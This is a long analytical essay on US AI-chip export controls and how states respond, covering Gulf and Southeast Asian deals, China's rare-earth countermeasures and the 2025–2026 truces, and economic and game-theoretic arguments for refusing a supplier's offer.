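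Better terms followed in July 2026, when BIS let the Emirati government and approved companies buy the chips without a licence. Under the rule, G42 and a second Emirati company must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their approval, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Emirati officials have indicated that American investors would own most of G42. The UAE may therefore have to give up majority ownership of the company it created to use the chips in order to keep its easy access to them.

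Other states could hardly copy this bargain. *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in the Hindustan Times, reports that the UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran and intercepted hundreds of missiles before it won the July terms. It also reports that Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and G42's chairman, had invested with others a total of $500 million in a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had started. Democrats in Congress call this a conflict of interest, which the White House denies. Because the military support and the investment may also have influenced the terms, outsiders cannot tell how much the limits on Chinese equipment mattered.

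Saudi Arabia gave less. Its state-owned AI company, Humain, publicly promised not to buy Huawei equipment (NDTV Profit), and the kingdom raised its pledge of investment in the United States from $600 billion to $1 trillion (Observer's *U.S. Approves Advanced Chip Sales to Middle East A.I. Giants*, 2025). Humain received the same allowance as G42, which is a small part of the 400,000 chips it expects to need over four years (Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*).

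Much of the computing power in the Gulf will serve American companies. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia agreed on up to 84 megawatts of new capacity, or about 27,000 chips, with 50 megawatts going to an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Washington approved 300,000 chips for Qatar on 23 November, and up to 200,000 of those will go into American-owned data centres, as Joseph Wilkins reports in *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined*. The host countries gain investment, rent and some capacity of their own, but their governments and companies can use less computing power than the chip totals suggest.

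### Malaysia and Singapore after the remote access rule

Malaysia accepted American conditions in stages. In July 2025 it began requiring permits for American AI chips leaving the country. In a trade agreement with Washington that October, it committed to aligning with American export controls and preventing its companies from undermining them. It had a large industry to protect. IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation* puts data-centre investment in Malaysia since 2021 at 385.7 billion ringgit, about $94 billion.

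Much of that industry depends on Chinese customers. People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Johor, the state next to Singapore, has some 60% of the country's data centres, and The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026) reports that ByteDance alone leases an estimated 90% of the state's computing capacity. Some of this capacity handles ordinary processing for TikTok, which needs no controlled chips, so Malaysia is less exposed to the rule than those shares suggest.

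Malaysia's concessions, which included signing one of the Trump administration's reciprocal trade agreements, did not exempt it from the November 2026 rule requiring licences for advanced chips. The rule also covers chips bound for Singapore, which had signed no such agreement. On 17 November shares in two Malaysian data-centre contractors, MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, fell by nearly 20%, and those of YTL Power, a partner of Nvidia, fell by almost 10%. YTL Power's shares had already fallen the week before, after reports that one of its customers might have diverted Nvidia chips to China.

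Financing then slowed. The data-centre companies DayOne and Firmus put their planned share listings on hold, and AirTrunk postponed raising $1.5 billion through a property trust. A banker in Kuala Lumpur told The Straits Times that his institution had paused new deals and expected the industry to wait three to six months for clarity. Chips may also arrive late. Report's *Сингапур ведет переговоры с США о сохранении доступа к передовым чипам* (2026) cites the Financial Times as saying the server makers Super Micro and Dell had told buyers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia to expect delays.

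Unused capacity could become expensive. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project told The Straits Times that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". Operators had reserved large amounts of electricity in advance, half of it for Chinese clients. In October, before the rule, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Ghani, had told parliament that data centres would have to pay for the electricity they contracted even if they did not use it. An operator that loses its Chinese customers may still owe for the electricity it reserved for them.

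The damage to the wider economy looks modest. In the worst case considered by the Malaysian bank CIMB, a six-month disruption to data centres and a delay to a quarter of construction would take 0.19 percentage points off growth in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Analysts at the investment bank Kenanga expect American companies, which are exempt from the new licence, to gain market share. They see little effect on the builders they follow, because those builders work mostly for Google, Amazon and Microsoft (The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026)).

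Malaysia responded by promising stricter compliance while it sought talks. Johari said on 18 November that operators who would not follow US rules "should not operate in Malaysia". A week later his ministry moved to have data centres bar seven companies that BIS had just blacklisted, including the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, which is under investigation for chip diversion (The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026)). The government also plans to make operators declare any chips under US controls. According to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), the ministry still had no details of operators' Chinese customers.

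That gap makes Malaysia a less clear example of a state that made concessions and got nothing in return. It had promised to prevent diversion without collecting the information needed to do so. The UAE, by contrast, accepted joint oversight of its data centres, and BIS has an export control officer there. Still, Malaysia's government could fairly conclude that partial compliance earned it little, which is close to Beijing's warning that concessions invite more demands.

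Singapore distinguishes more firmly between cooperation and enforcement. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help American officials check companies in Singapore, but said that "we are not here to implement or enforce the export controls of other countries". He added that businesses there must still comply with the foreign controls that apply to them, according to The Business Times' *Singapore can manage impact of US chip curbs on transhipments*. Singapore also argues that trade statistics overstate how large a destination it is. In one quarter of 2024, customers billed there accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue, but goods shipped there accounted for less than 1%.

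Talks on access have produced no exemption so far. After a call on 17 November between a Singaporean minister and Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, the two governments agreed to work on "practical arrangements" for trusted users (CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*). Ten days later, Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong said Singapore was still negotiating and reviewing its own monitoring of illegal trade (The Business Times' *Singapore has not confirmed reports of Nvidia shipment halts*). Singapore may have less to lose than Malaysia. Keppel, a large local operator, expects little effect because American cloud companies have taken most of its capacity there (The Business Times' *'Chilling effect'*).

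### India

India has bought foreign chips without giving up much in return. The United States cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have placed India in the second tier. In February 2026 the two countries agreed in a joint statement to increase trade in AI chips and other data-centre goods. India was also not among the five countries that BIS added to its licence list in November.

India's national programme, the IndiaAI Mission, shows how a state can spread the benefit of imported chips. The government approved about $1.25 billion for it in March 2024. Private data-centre companies supply the chips, which are mostly American, and the state subsidises their use by start-ups and universities. By late 2025 the programme offered more than 38,000 chips at an average of about 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar. India is also starting a chip industry by paying for factories at home, but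 these will use much older processes than AI chips need, so for now they cannot replace the imports.

### The risk that access is withdrawn

The main objection to all these arrangements is that the supplier can end them. This happened with AI models in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it disabled the models for everyone, and governments and businesses in allied countries lost access without warning. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) concludes that access to such models is a privilege the producing state can revoke within days, even from allies.

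A state can reduce this risk by choosing what it buys. A customer who uses a model over the internet has nothing left when the provider switches it off, and Tencent's lost deal with Oracle shows that rented chips can be withdrawn almost as quickly. Even if deliveries stop, a state with chips on its own territory can keep running an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. But the chips age, and the supplier's government can still penalise forbidden uses of them.

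Supporters of buying also doubt that most states have a real alternative. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined American and Chinese share of the computing power for leading models at about 90%, and say the cost of training at the frontier grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Over three years that compounds to:

2³ = 8 and 3.5³ ≈ 43

A government that can just afford a leading model today could thus pay for at most an eighth of one in three years on the same budget. Making chips domestically is no easier. Japan has committed more than a trillion yen to Rapidus, which aims to make leading-edge chips, yet the company relies on technology from the American company IBM and lithography machines from ASML.

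Buying chips from China also carries risks. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that a national AI project would use Huawei's Ascend chips, days after BIS warned against them. The government retracted the announcement within about a day.

Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that small and middle powers negotiate guarantees of access, keep control of how they run models, use open-weight models as a hedge and pool computing power with their neighbours. They think most states cannot realistically train models at the leaders' pace.

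European governments have responded more ambitiously, though they still buy American chips. The AI Diffusion Rule would have put 17 of the EU's 27 members in the second tier, which angered EU officials because it split the single market. In February 2025, a month after the rule appeared, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The EU has also backed a €240 million project to design European processors for supercomputers and AI, and Britain has promised up to £100 million to buy chips from British start-ups. In August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips, far more than the two chip programmes are worth. The gigafactories would protect Europe against losing access to rented computing, but if they run on Nvidia hardware, the US government will still decide whether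 Europe can replace that hardware.

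## The case for hitting back and bargaining

A state under export controls can also retaliate against the country that imposed them. If American factories and weapons makers need a material that the restricted state supplies, that state can withhold it until Washington makes concessions. The threat of retaliation may also deter new controls, since officials who expect each new chip rule to lead to a shortage have a reason to write fewer of them.

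Few states could attempt to hit back and bargain. When President Trump raised tariffs on almost every trading partner in April 2025, only China fought back with full force, according to a Reuters analysis in The Standard, *Trump's new tariffs aim to prise global trade from China's grip*. China refines most of the world's rare earths, and it used export controls on them to show that it could halt industries from cars to defence, the kind of deterrence Xi Jinping had called for in 2020.

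In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Triolo argues that the mineral controls have fundamentally changed the relationship and will constrain American action against China for at least a decade. He notes that every American missile guidance system contains rare-earth magnets and that substitutes for the Chinese supply are years away. Triolo works for a consultancy and wants Washington to narrow its chip controls, so he has some reason to stress their drawbacks.

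### How the mineral controls work

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which are used in magnets that stay strong in the heat of an electric motor or a missile. *Çin'den nadir toprak elementlerinin ihracatına ilişkin yeni karar*, an article in the Turkish business newspaper Ekonomim, puts China's share at about 69% of world production and 85% of processing capacity. The processing share matters more, because a country that mines its own ore may still have to send it to China for refining.

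China's position in some other minerals is even stronger. *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites US Geological Survey estimates that China produced 99% of the world's primary gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony in 2025. Chipmakers use gallium in power electronics and radio chips. Many countries refine aluminium, which yields gallium as a by-product, so China's share owes more to low prices than to geology.

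A Chinese exporter of a controlled mineral must apply to the Ministry of Commerce for a licence and identify the buyer and the intended use. The ministry can approve the application, refuse it or delay a decision. It can therefore tighten supply without announcing anything, and a foreign government will struggle to prove that a delay is deliberate.

A December 2024 notice sets stricter terms for the United States. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) describes its two clauses. The first bans exports of dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses, to American military users or for military purposes. The second generally prohibits exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to any American buyer, and requires closer checks on graphite.

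In October 2025 Beijing went further and claimed authority over goods made outside China. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export a product if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). For a component worth $20,000 the threshold would be:

20,000 × 0.001 = $20

The United States has a similar rule for foreign goods with American content, but its usual threshold is 25%. Other parts of the Chinese package resembled American practice. One covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology, much as the foreign direct product rule covers chips made with American tools. Another treated companies at least half owned by a blacklisted company as blacklisted too. Ekonomim reports that Beijing also restricted the technology for mining, separating and recycling rare earths,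 for making magnets, and for assembling and repairing the production lines. These restrictions would make it harder for other countries to build their own refineries, just as American controls on chipmaking tools make it harder for China to build chip factories.

The ministry said that under the package it would review case by case any application to use the materials to make logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, a category that includes every leading AI chip. Beijing could therefore have delayed supplies to TSMC or ASML. However, the provisions on foreign-made goods were not due to start until 1 December 2025, and a truce was reached before then.

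### From gallium to the Busan truce

China's first mineral controls in the chip dispute did little to change American policy. It began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium in August 2023. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* reports that gallium prices jumped and buyers scrambled for other sources, but BIS tightened its chip rules that October. On 3 December 2024, a day after BIS released its controls on high-bandwidth memory, China banned sales of both metals to the United States. The ban caused shortages, and some companies rerouted shipments through third countries, according to Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025), which cites Reuters. Six weeks later the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, its broadest chip control.

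These metals were probably too small a part of the American economy to give Beijing much leverage. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete ban on both would cut American output by about $3.4 billion, or roughly 0.01%.

China's controls on rare earths had a much larger effect. On 4 April 2025 it began requiring licences for seven of them and for magnets that contain them. Exports fell sharply while companies waited for approval, and Ford shut a Chicago car plant for a week in May. The immediate cause was Trump's tariffs of two days earlier, as reported in *China has agreed to address US concerns over rare earth shortages* (Reuters, in The Express Tribune, 2026). Triolo presents the licences, which he says had been in preparation since 2022, as a response to the chip controls, but the timing fits the tariffs better.

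In May 2025 China and the United States agreed in Geneva to cut tariffs for 90 days. Rare earths remained scarce, so the United States stopped sales of chip-design software to China. After negotiators met again in London in June, China approved more magnet exports, and the United States allowed the software sales to resume in early July.

The next round began on 29 September 2025, when BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any company at least 50% owned by one or more of them. The National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explains that an exporter who cannot establish who owns a customer may need a licence. Ten days after the rule was issued, Beijing announced its expanded rare-earth controls. Trump responded by threatening an additional 100% tariff and a ban on exports of critical software.

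Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and reached a deal. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year and dropped the threatened tariff. China suspended its October controls and its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers. It also agreed to issue general licences for exports of these three minerals, as well as graphite and rare earths, to American users and their suppliers, according to Fortune (2025).

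The two governments gave different accounts of what China had promised. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) said China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on critical minerals, but China's Ministry of Commerce suspended only some of them. Its Notice 70, *公布暂停实施商务部、海关总署公告2025年第55号、56号、57号、58号及商务部公告2025年第61号、62号的决定* (2025), suspended the six October notices until 10 November 2026. Its Notice 72, *公布调整实施商务部公告2024年第46号的决定* (2025), suspended only the second clause of the December 2024 notice, until 27 November 2026. Neither suspended the April licences, which had done the most damage.

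### The summits of 2026

The April licences still restricted supply when Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026. The White House said afterwards that China would address American concerns about shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, but Beijing's statements did not mention a rare-earth deal, as S&P Global (2026) pointed out. The two sides also agreed to set up a Board of Trade for non-sensitive goods and a Board of Investment, according to China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit* (2026).

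Xi made a return visit to Washington in September. On the 23rd, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would run until 10 January 2027, two months longer than planned. He said the governments were exploring "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things", according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). He added that China was buying the soybeans it had promised, but not enough other American farm goods. NDTV Profit reports that in early November, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, also complained to Vice Premier He Lifeng that rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly.

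BIS then extended its pause on the Affiliates Rule, and on 9 November China extended the pause on its October 2025 controls, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*.

A week later BIS announced the remote access rule. On 17 November China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said that the restrictions departed from the consensus between Trump and Xi, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The rule took effect two days later, while the two leaders were meeting in Shenzhen. Xi had greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other leader since taking office. China's account of the talks did not mention AI chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

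On 24 November China also extended its suspension of the gallium ban, so reports may give different end dates. The current end date is 27 January 2027, set by the ministry's notice 59 of 2026, according to a report in World Journal. The main Chinese controls now stand as follows.

| Control | Introduced | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences for gallium and germanium | August 2023 | In force |
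| Ban on dual-use exports to the US military | December 2024 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | December 2024 | On hold until 27 January 2027 |
| Export licences for seven rare earths and related magnets | April 2025 | In force |
| Wider rare-earth controls, including on foreign-made goods | October 2025 | On hold until 10 January 2027 |

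The day after China's extension, Washington proposed a 20% tariff on Chinese goods because of alleged industrial overcapacity. The rate could rise to 40% if talks collapse, according to Business Standard's *Trump seeks to keep leverage over Xi with 40% China tariff threat*. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, told Bloomberg that Washington was using the prospect of higher tariffs to secure mineral shipments and more farm purchases. The threat gives Beijing another reason to hesitate before restoring its controls.

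The Commerce Ministry said it reserved the right to respond, but also pressed for a smaller deal the two sides had reached in September, under which each would cut tariffs on $30 billion of the other's goods. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. additional tariffs on China, other economies* (2026) reports that Washington had left those goods out of the proposed tariff and that the ministry wanted the cuts to start soon. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

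### Pressure on companies

China can also pressure companies that depend on its market or factories. In May 2023 the Cyberspace Administration ruled that products from Micron, the American memory maker, posed a security risk and barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying them. Micron lost most of its Chinese data-centre business, but BIS did not relax its rules.

In the autumn of 2025 Chinese regulators opened an anti-dumping case on American analogue chips and an antitrust case against the phone-chip designer Qualcomm, in addition to the case against Nvidia. Fortune reports that under the Busan deal China would end its investigations of American companies in the chip supply chain. Such cases are useful in bargaining because Beijing loses almost nothing by dropping them.

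Nexperia makes simple chips in Europe, many of them for cars. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, was already on the Entity List, and the Affiliates Rule would have extended the restrictions to Nexperia. The Dutch government took control of Nexperia on 30 September 2025, the day after BIS issued the rule, citing concerns about how its Chinese chief executive was running it. Within days China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packages about 70% of its chips, and carmakers on several continents cut production or warned that they would have to. China agreed to let shipments resume as part of the Busan deal, according to TVB News' *White House releases fact sheet with new details on U.S.-China trade deal* (2025). The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

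Nexperia's chips cost very little, and other companies make similar ones, but carmakers need time to approve a new supplier. China could therefore use an ordinary product as leverage, at least for a few months. European and Japanese manufacturers suffered much of the harm, though they had no say in the American rule.

Two recent measures give Beijing further options. From 29 December 2026, exporters will need licences for certain fast, weather-resistant legged robots and their parts. The Standard's *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology*, a Reuters report, suggests that Beijing may intend to exploit its near-monopoly in many robotics supply chains. According to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026), officials justified the controls by saying that such robots can do military reconnaissance and bomb disposal,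 and did not present the controls as retaliation. Since 1 December, the government can also restrict the business of foreign companies that harm Chinese investors, according to Kommersant. The day before, the US State Department warned American companies that China might seize or freeze their assets.

### Whether retaliation changed American policy

The suspension of the Affiliates Rule is Beijing's clearest success. China announced its controls ten days after the rule. The two sides then suspended their measures together and later extended both suspensions to the same date. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes the American suspension as made in exchange for the Chinese one. But the exchange only restored the situation of September 2025, and every older chip control is still in place. BIS can also bring the rule back without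 further notice.

The return of chip-design software in July 2025 looks like a similar trade. But Washington had cut off the software partly because rare earths were not arriving, so Beijing was recovering something that its own pressure had led it to lose.

The evidence that China used rare earths to regain access to Nvidia's H20 chip is mixed. Washington agreed to license the chip again in July 2025, after the London talks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that the chip was part of the deal on magnets, but in June the administration had denied trading chips for rare earths. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had also lobbied Trump in person, and some officials wanted Chinese developers to keep using American technology. Rare earths probably helped, though Washington might have changed course without them. Beijing gained little in any case, since it soon told Chinese companies not to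 buy the chip.

China did not gain access to Nvidia's best products by bargaining. After the Busan meeting, Trump said China still could not have Blackwell chips. CNA reports that in November 2026 he told Fox News the United States might sell them to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

The fall in American tariffs has at least two causes. China's rare-earth controls helped pressure Washington to back down in 2025, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. But in February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down many of the tariffs for reasons unrelated to minerals. The proposed 20% duty would raise the average rate on Chinese goods to about 31%, close to its level before the ruling, according to Bloomberg Economics estimates in Business Standard.

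If the mineral controls deter new chip rules, most of the effect would be invisible, because nobody can count the rules officials decided against. Washington has shown some signs of restraint. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit describes a tacit understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept minerals flowing. Triolo notes that in February 2026 the Pentagon withdrew an updated list of alleged Chinese military companies under pressure from the White House. According to CNA, Trump also put off tougher chip limits before the Shenzhen summit, saying, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there." That remark suggests the wish for a pleasant summit mattered, perhaps as much as any fear of shortages.

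The remote access rule is the main evidence against deterrence. BIS issued it during the truce, three days before the two presidents met. Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, told NDTV Profit's source that Washington was presenting the rule as closing loopholes rather than adding restrictions. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) says that BIS treats remote access as a form of diversion. On that reading, the rule did not break the understanding. Beijing insists that it did. Neither government has published a promise not to add restrictions, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

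Beijing has not announced any measure that it calls a response to the rule. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and should hold off on restoring its rare-earth controls because restoring them would destroy the truce. The article, which NDTV carried, also said that Chinese leaders see Trump as more accommodating than other American officials. This restraint exposes a weakness in the strategy. Carrying out the threat would also bring back high tariffs on China, so the threat is credible against a very large American step but less credible against a smaller one. Washington can therefore tighten its controls through a series of smaller steps.

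The next test may come from Congress, where Democrats won both chambers in November. The proposed MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA these restrictions were likely to be "a pretty big red line" for Beijing. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects China to fall back on rare-earth restrictions if the new Congress leads to another round of retaliation.

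### The search for other suppliers

Each time China restricts a mineral, it gives customers a reason to find or build another source. After China held back rare earths during a territorial dispute in 2010, Japan helped finance the Australian producer Lynas, built up stocks and reduced its use of the metals. Over more than a decade, China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from about 90% to roughly 60%.

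American policy now pushes in the same direction. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. The company plans to make 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year in the United States and to start up its second, larger plant in 2028. *US-China-Handelsfrieden* (2026), from the German site Aktiencheck, gives figures that help put this in proportion. China exported 41,892 tonnes of magnets from January to August 2026, a record, but only 9.6% went to the United States. At a yearly rate, American buyers received:

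41,892 × 0.096 ÷ 8 × 12 ≈ 6,000 tonnes

If MP Materials meets its target, it could make more magnets than the United States now imports directly from China. But the United States also buys many magnets inside finished motors and machines, so its full needs are larger. Magnets built for high temperatures also usually contain dysprosium or terbium, two heavy rare earths that almost no country but China refines.

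Yttrium, one of the seven metals under the April 2025 licences, shows how scarce supply can become in the meantime. Manufacturers use it to protect turbine blades in aircraft engines and gas power plants. UA.News' *China extends pause on rare-earth export restrictions* reports that Chinese exports of yttrium oxide are about two-fifths of their 2023–2024 average. In Europe the metal costs about $1.15 million a tonne, about 125 times its price in China. Japan received 4,000 kilograms of the oxide in September 2026, down from 51,000 a year earlier, although a separate quarrel with Beijing over Taiwan probably accounts for some of that fall. Lynas plans to start producing yttrium in Malaysia in 2028, and USA Rare Earth has shipped its first samples from a demonstration plant.

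A price 125 times higher ought to attract new producers, but China could resume exports and bring the price down before a new plant has repaid its cost. That is why MP Materials wanted a guaranteed price and other American producers want assurances of steady demand. Beijing can use the same risk to slow its competitors, by restricting exports enough to keep its leverage and then easing the restrictions when rivals look for finance.

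In November 2026 Trump said the United States would have all the rare earths it needed in 10 months, but the Pentagon is planning for a longer wait. Interfax, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Pentagon intends to stop granting routine exemptions for Chinese minerals in weapons from 1 January 2027 but has told contractors it will still allow exceptions. Contractors had warned that without Chinese materials they could not supply the missiles, munitions and engines needed for the conflict with Iran. American output of permanent magnets and tungsten is proving especially hard to increase.

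Chinese rare-earth exports to the United States may have shrunk during the truce. UDN's *陸鬆綁稀土輸美延長兩個月 鎵、鍺、銻及石墨等兩用物項至明年1月27日* (2026) cites a think-tank estimate that they fell by 75% in the year after the Busan deal. The article does not specify which products the estimate covers, and some American buyers may have found other sources or drawn on stocks. If the figure is roughly right, Beijing has used the April licences to keep up much of its pressure while formally observing the truce. It has also given American buyers a strong reason to support the new mines and magnet plants, most of which will not produce much before 2028.

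## Whether it can be rational to refuse a useful offer

Several theories explain why a government that understands its own interests might block its companies from buying H200s they want, even though the companies lose useful chips and gain nothing immediately. Most of these theories concern what the supplier could do after the sale. They differ from the simplest view of trade, which treats the refusal as a mistake because both sides of a voluntary sale expect to benefit.

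### How trade gives the supplier power

The economist Albert Hirschman made one of the earliest such arguments in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which drew on Nazi Germany's dealings with its smaller neighbours. A country that can stop a trade has power over a partner that would suffer without it. The extent of that power depends on how much the partner gains from the trade, how long it would need to find substitutes, and how hard the industries that rely on the trade will press their government to keep it going.

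A generous offer can therefore give the supplier more power than a stingy one. Germany paid Balkan farmers above world prices, and by 1938 it was buying more than half of Bulgaria's exports, though those purchases made up less than 2% of German imports. Howard Lutnick described much the same strategy when he said Washington wanted Chinese developers addicted to American technology.

Bulgaria could at least have looked for another customer. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) studies networks in which looking elsewhere hardly helps, because most of the traffic passes through a few hubs. Banks join the SWIFT messaging system because other banks already use it, and each new member makes it harder for a rival system to start. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

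Farrell and Newman tested the idea on financial messaging and the internet, but it fits chips well. TSMC, ASML and Nvidia are hubs, and the foreign direct product rule gives Washington authority over much of what they make. The remote access rule also helps Washington watch, because suppliers must ask data centres who their customers are.

Hubs are hard to leave because a challenger must persuade many users to move together. A Chinese developer that switches to Huawei's chips on its own gives up Nvidia's software and the pool of programmers trained to use it. If every developer switches, software and trained programmers become available for Huawei's chips too. A government may therefore have a reason to refuse Nvidia's chips on behalf of companies that would each rather buy them.

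### Promises that nobody can enforce

A buyer would worry less about dependence if the supplier could promise never to exploit it. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) shows why such a promise can fail even between governments that understand each other perfectly. Fearon asks why states fight at all when war destroys things they could have divided between them.

In one version of his model, state A makes a demand in each period, and state B either accepts it or fights. A's chance of winning a war is p₁ today and will rise to p₂ in the next period. A would like to promise moderate demands later so that B has no reason to fight now. But once A is stronger, it will ask for all that its strength can get, and no court can hold it to its promise. B does better to fight at once if

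δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here c is B's cost of fighting, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight both states give to the next period relative to the present one. Suppose A's chance of winning will rise from 40% to 60% and δ is 0.9. The left side is then 0.14 and the right side is 0.01c, so B fights unless the war would cost it more than 14 times what the whole prize is worth in one period.

For chips, "fighting" means refusing to buy, and A's growing strength is the leverage a supplier gains as the buyer's own industry loses customers. The purchase itself would cause that shift in power. Fearon discusses a similar case, in which a state is asked to give up a source of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded tiny islands from Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they thought he would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both had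 wanted to avoid.

Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible things are commitment problems too. The two sides would do better to draw lots for the prize than to fight over it, if each trusted the other to accept the result. This reasoning would apply to a government that says it cannot bargain over sovereignty because sovereignty cannot be divided.

Fearon adds that a concession leads to war in this way only if even the smallest possible transfer would change the balance of power abruptly. This weakens the case for refusing every chip, because chips come in small lots. A government can admit 10,000, see what happens to its own chipmakers and then stop. The case for refusal is stronger when the offer would open the whole market at once.

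Whether refusal is rational also depends on how much is at stake. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to the race for AI far more capable than people. It finds a significant risk that a state would attack a rival before the rival built such a system. A government that shared this view would fear depending on American chips but also want as many of them as possible right away.

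### Expecting the next dispute

States also differ in how much future conflict they expect. Drezner (1999) argues in *The Sanctions Paradox* that a government under economic pressure weighs its immediate loss against the effect of a concession on later disputes. If it expects many disputes with the same opponent, it worries that by giving way it will strengthen that opponent and gain a reputation for yielding. Countries therefore sanction adversaries often but get little from them, and seldom sanction allies, who concede a good deal. Drezner (1998) tested these predictions statistically in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* and found strong support for them.

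The responses to the chip controls follow this pattern. The UAE and Malaysia, which expect few serious conflicts with Washington, accepted many of its conditions, while China did not. But China also has a large home market and its own chip industry, so it was in a position to refuse and Malaysia was not. The comparison therefore does not show whether China refused because it expects conflict with Washington or because it was better able to do without the offer.

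Reputation can justify a refusal that, taken alone, loses money. Fearon points out that a small state may fight a war it expects to lose so that others will think it hard to subjugate. This works only if others can see the resistance and are unsure beforehand how much pain the state will bear. China's refusals are an odd signal by this standard because officials mostly gave their instructions to companies in private, although Nvidia's collapsing sales in China made the result public.

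Domestic audiences can also push leaders to refuse. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) argues that nationalism makes people willing to bear considerable hardship when they think a foreigner is attacking the nation's interests. Rulers can also shift the hardship onto groups with little influence. Leaders who have publicly promised never to give in to foreign pressure would suffer politically for accepting humiliating terms, while the companies that go without the chips bear most of the commercial cost. Refusal may therefore be rational for the leadership even if the country loses overall.

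### Rejecting an unfair share

People sometimes refuse an offer only because they find it unfair. *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reported the first experiment on the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the division. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, so a proposer who expected this would offer almost nothing.

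The players behaved differently. Falk reports in *Experimental and behavioral economics* that proposers dividing 4 or 10 German marks offered 37% on average, and 7 of the 21 offered half. When experienced players met a week later, the average offer was 32% and responders rejected 5 of the 21 offers. Güth and Kocher (2013) report in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* that proposers usually offer 40–50%, and that responders almost always accept these offers but reject most offers below 20%.

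Güth and Kocher conclude that the results refute the idea that people care only about their own material gain. A person can rationally give up some gain for the sake of fairness, so the results do not show that people are irrational. Responders can also earn more when proposers expect them to reject small shares, because offering about 40% or more then earns proposers the most money.

China's refusal of the H20 may have led Washington to offer the much better H200 a few months later, though China also had other motives for refusing.

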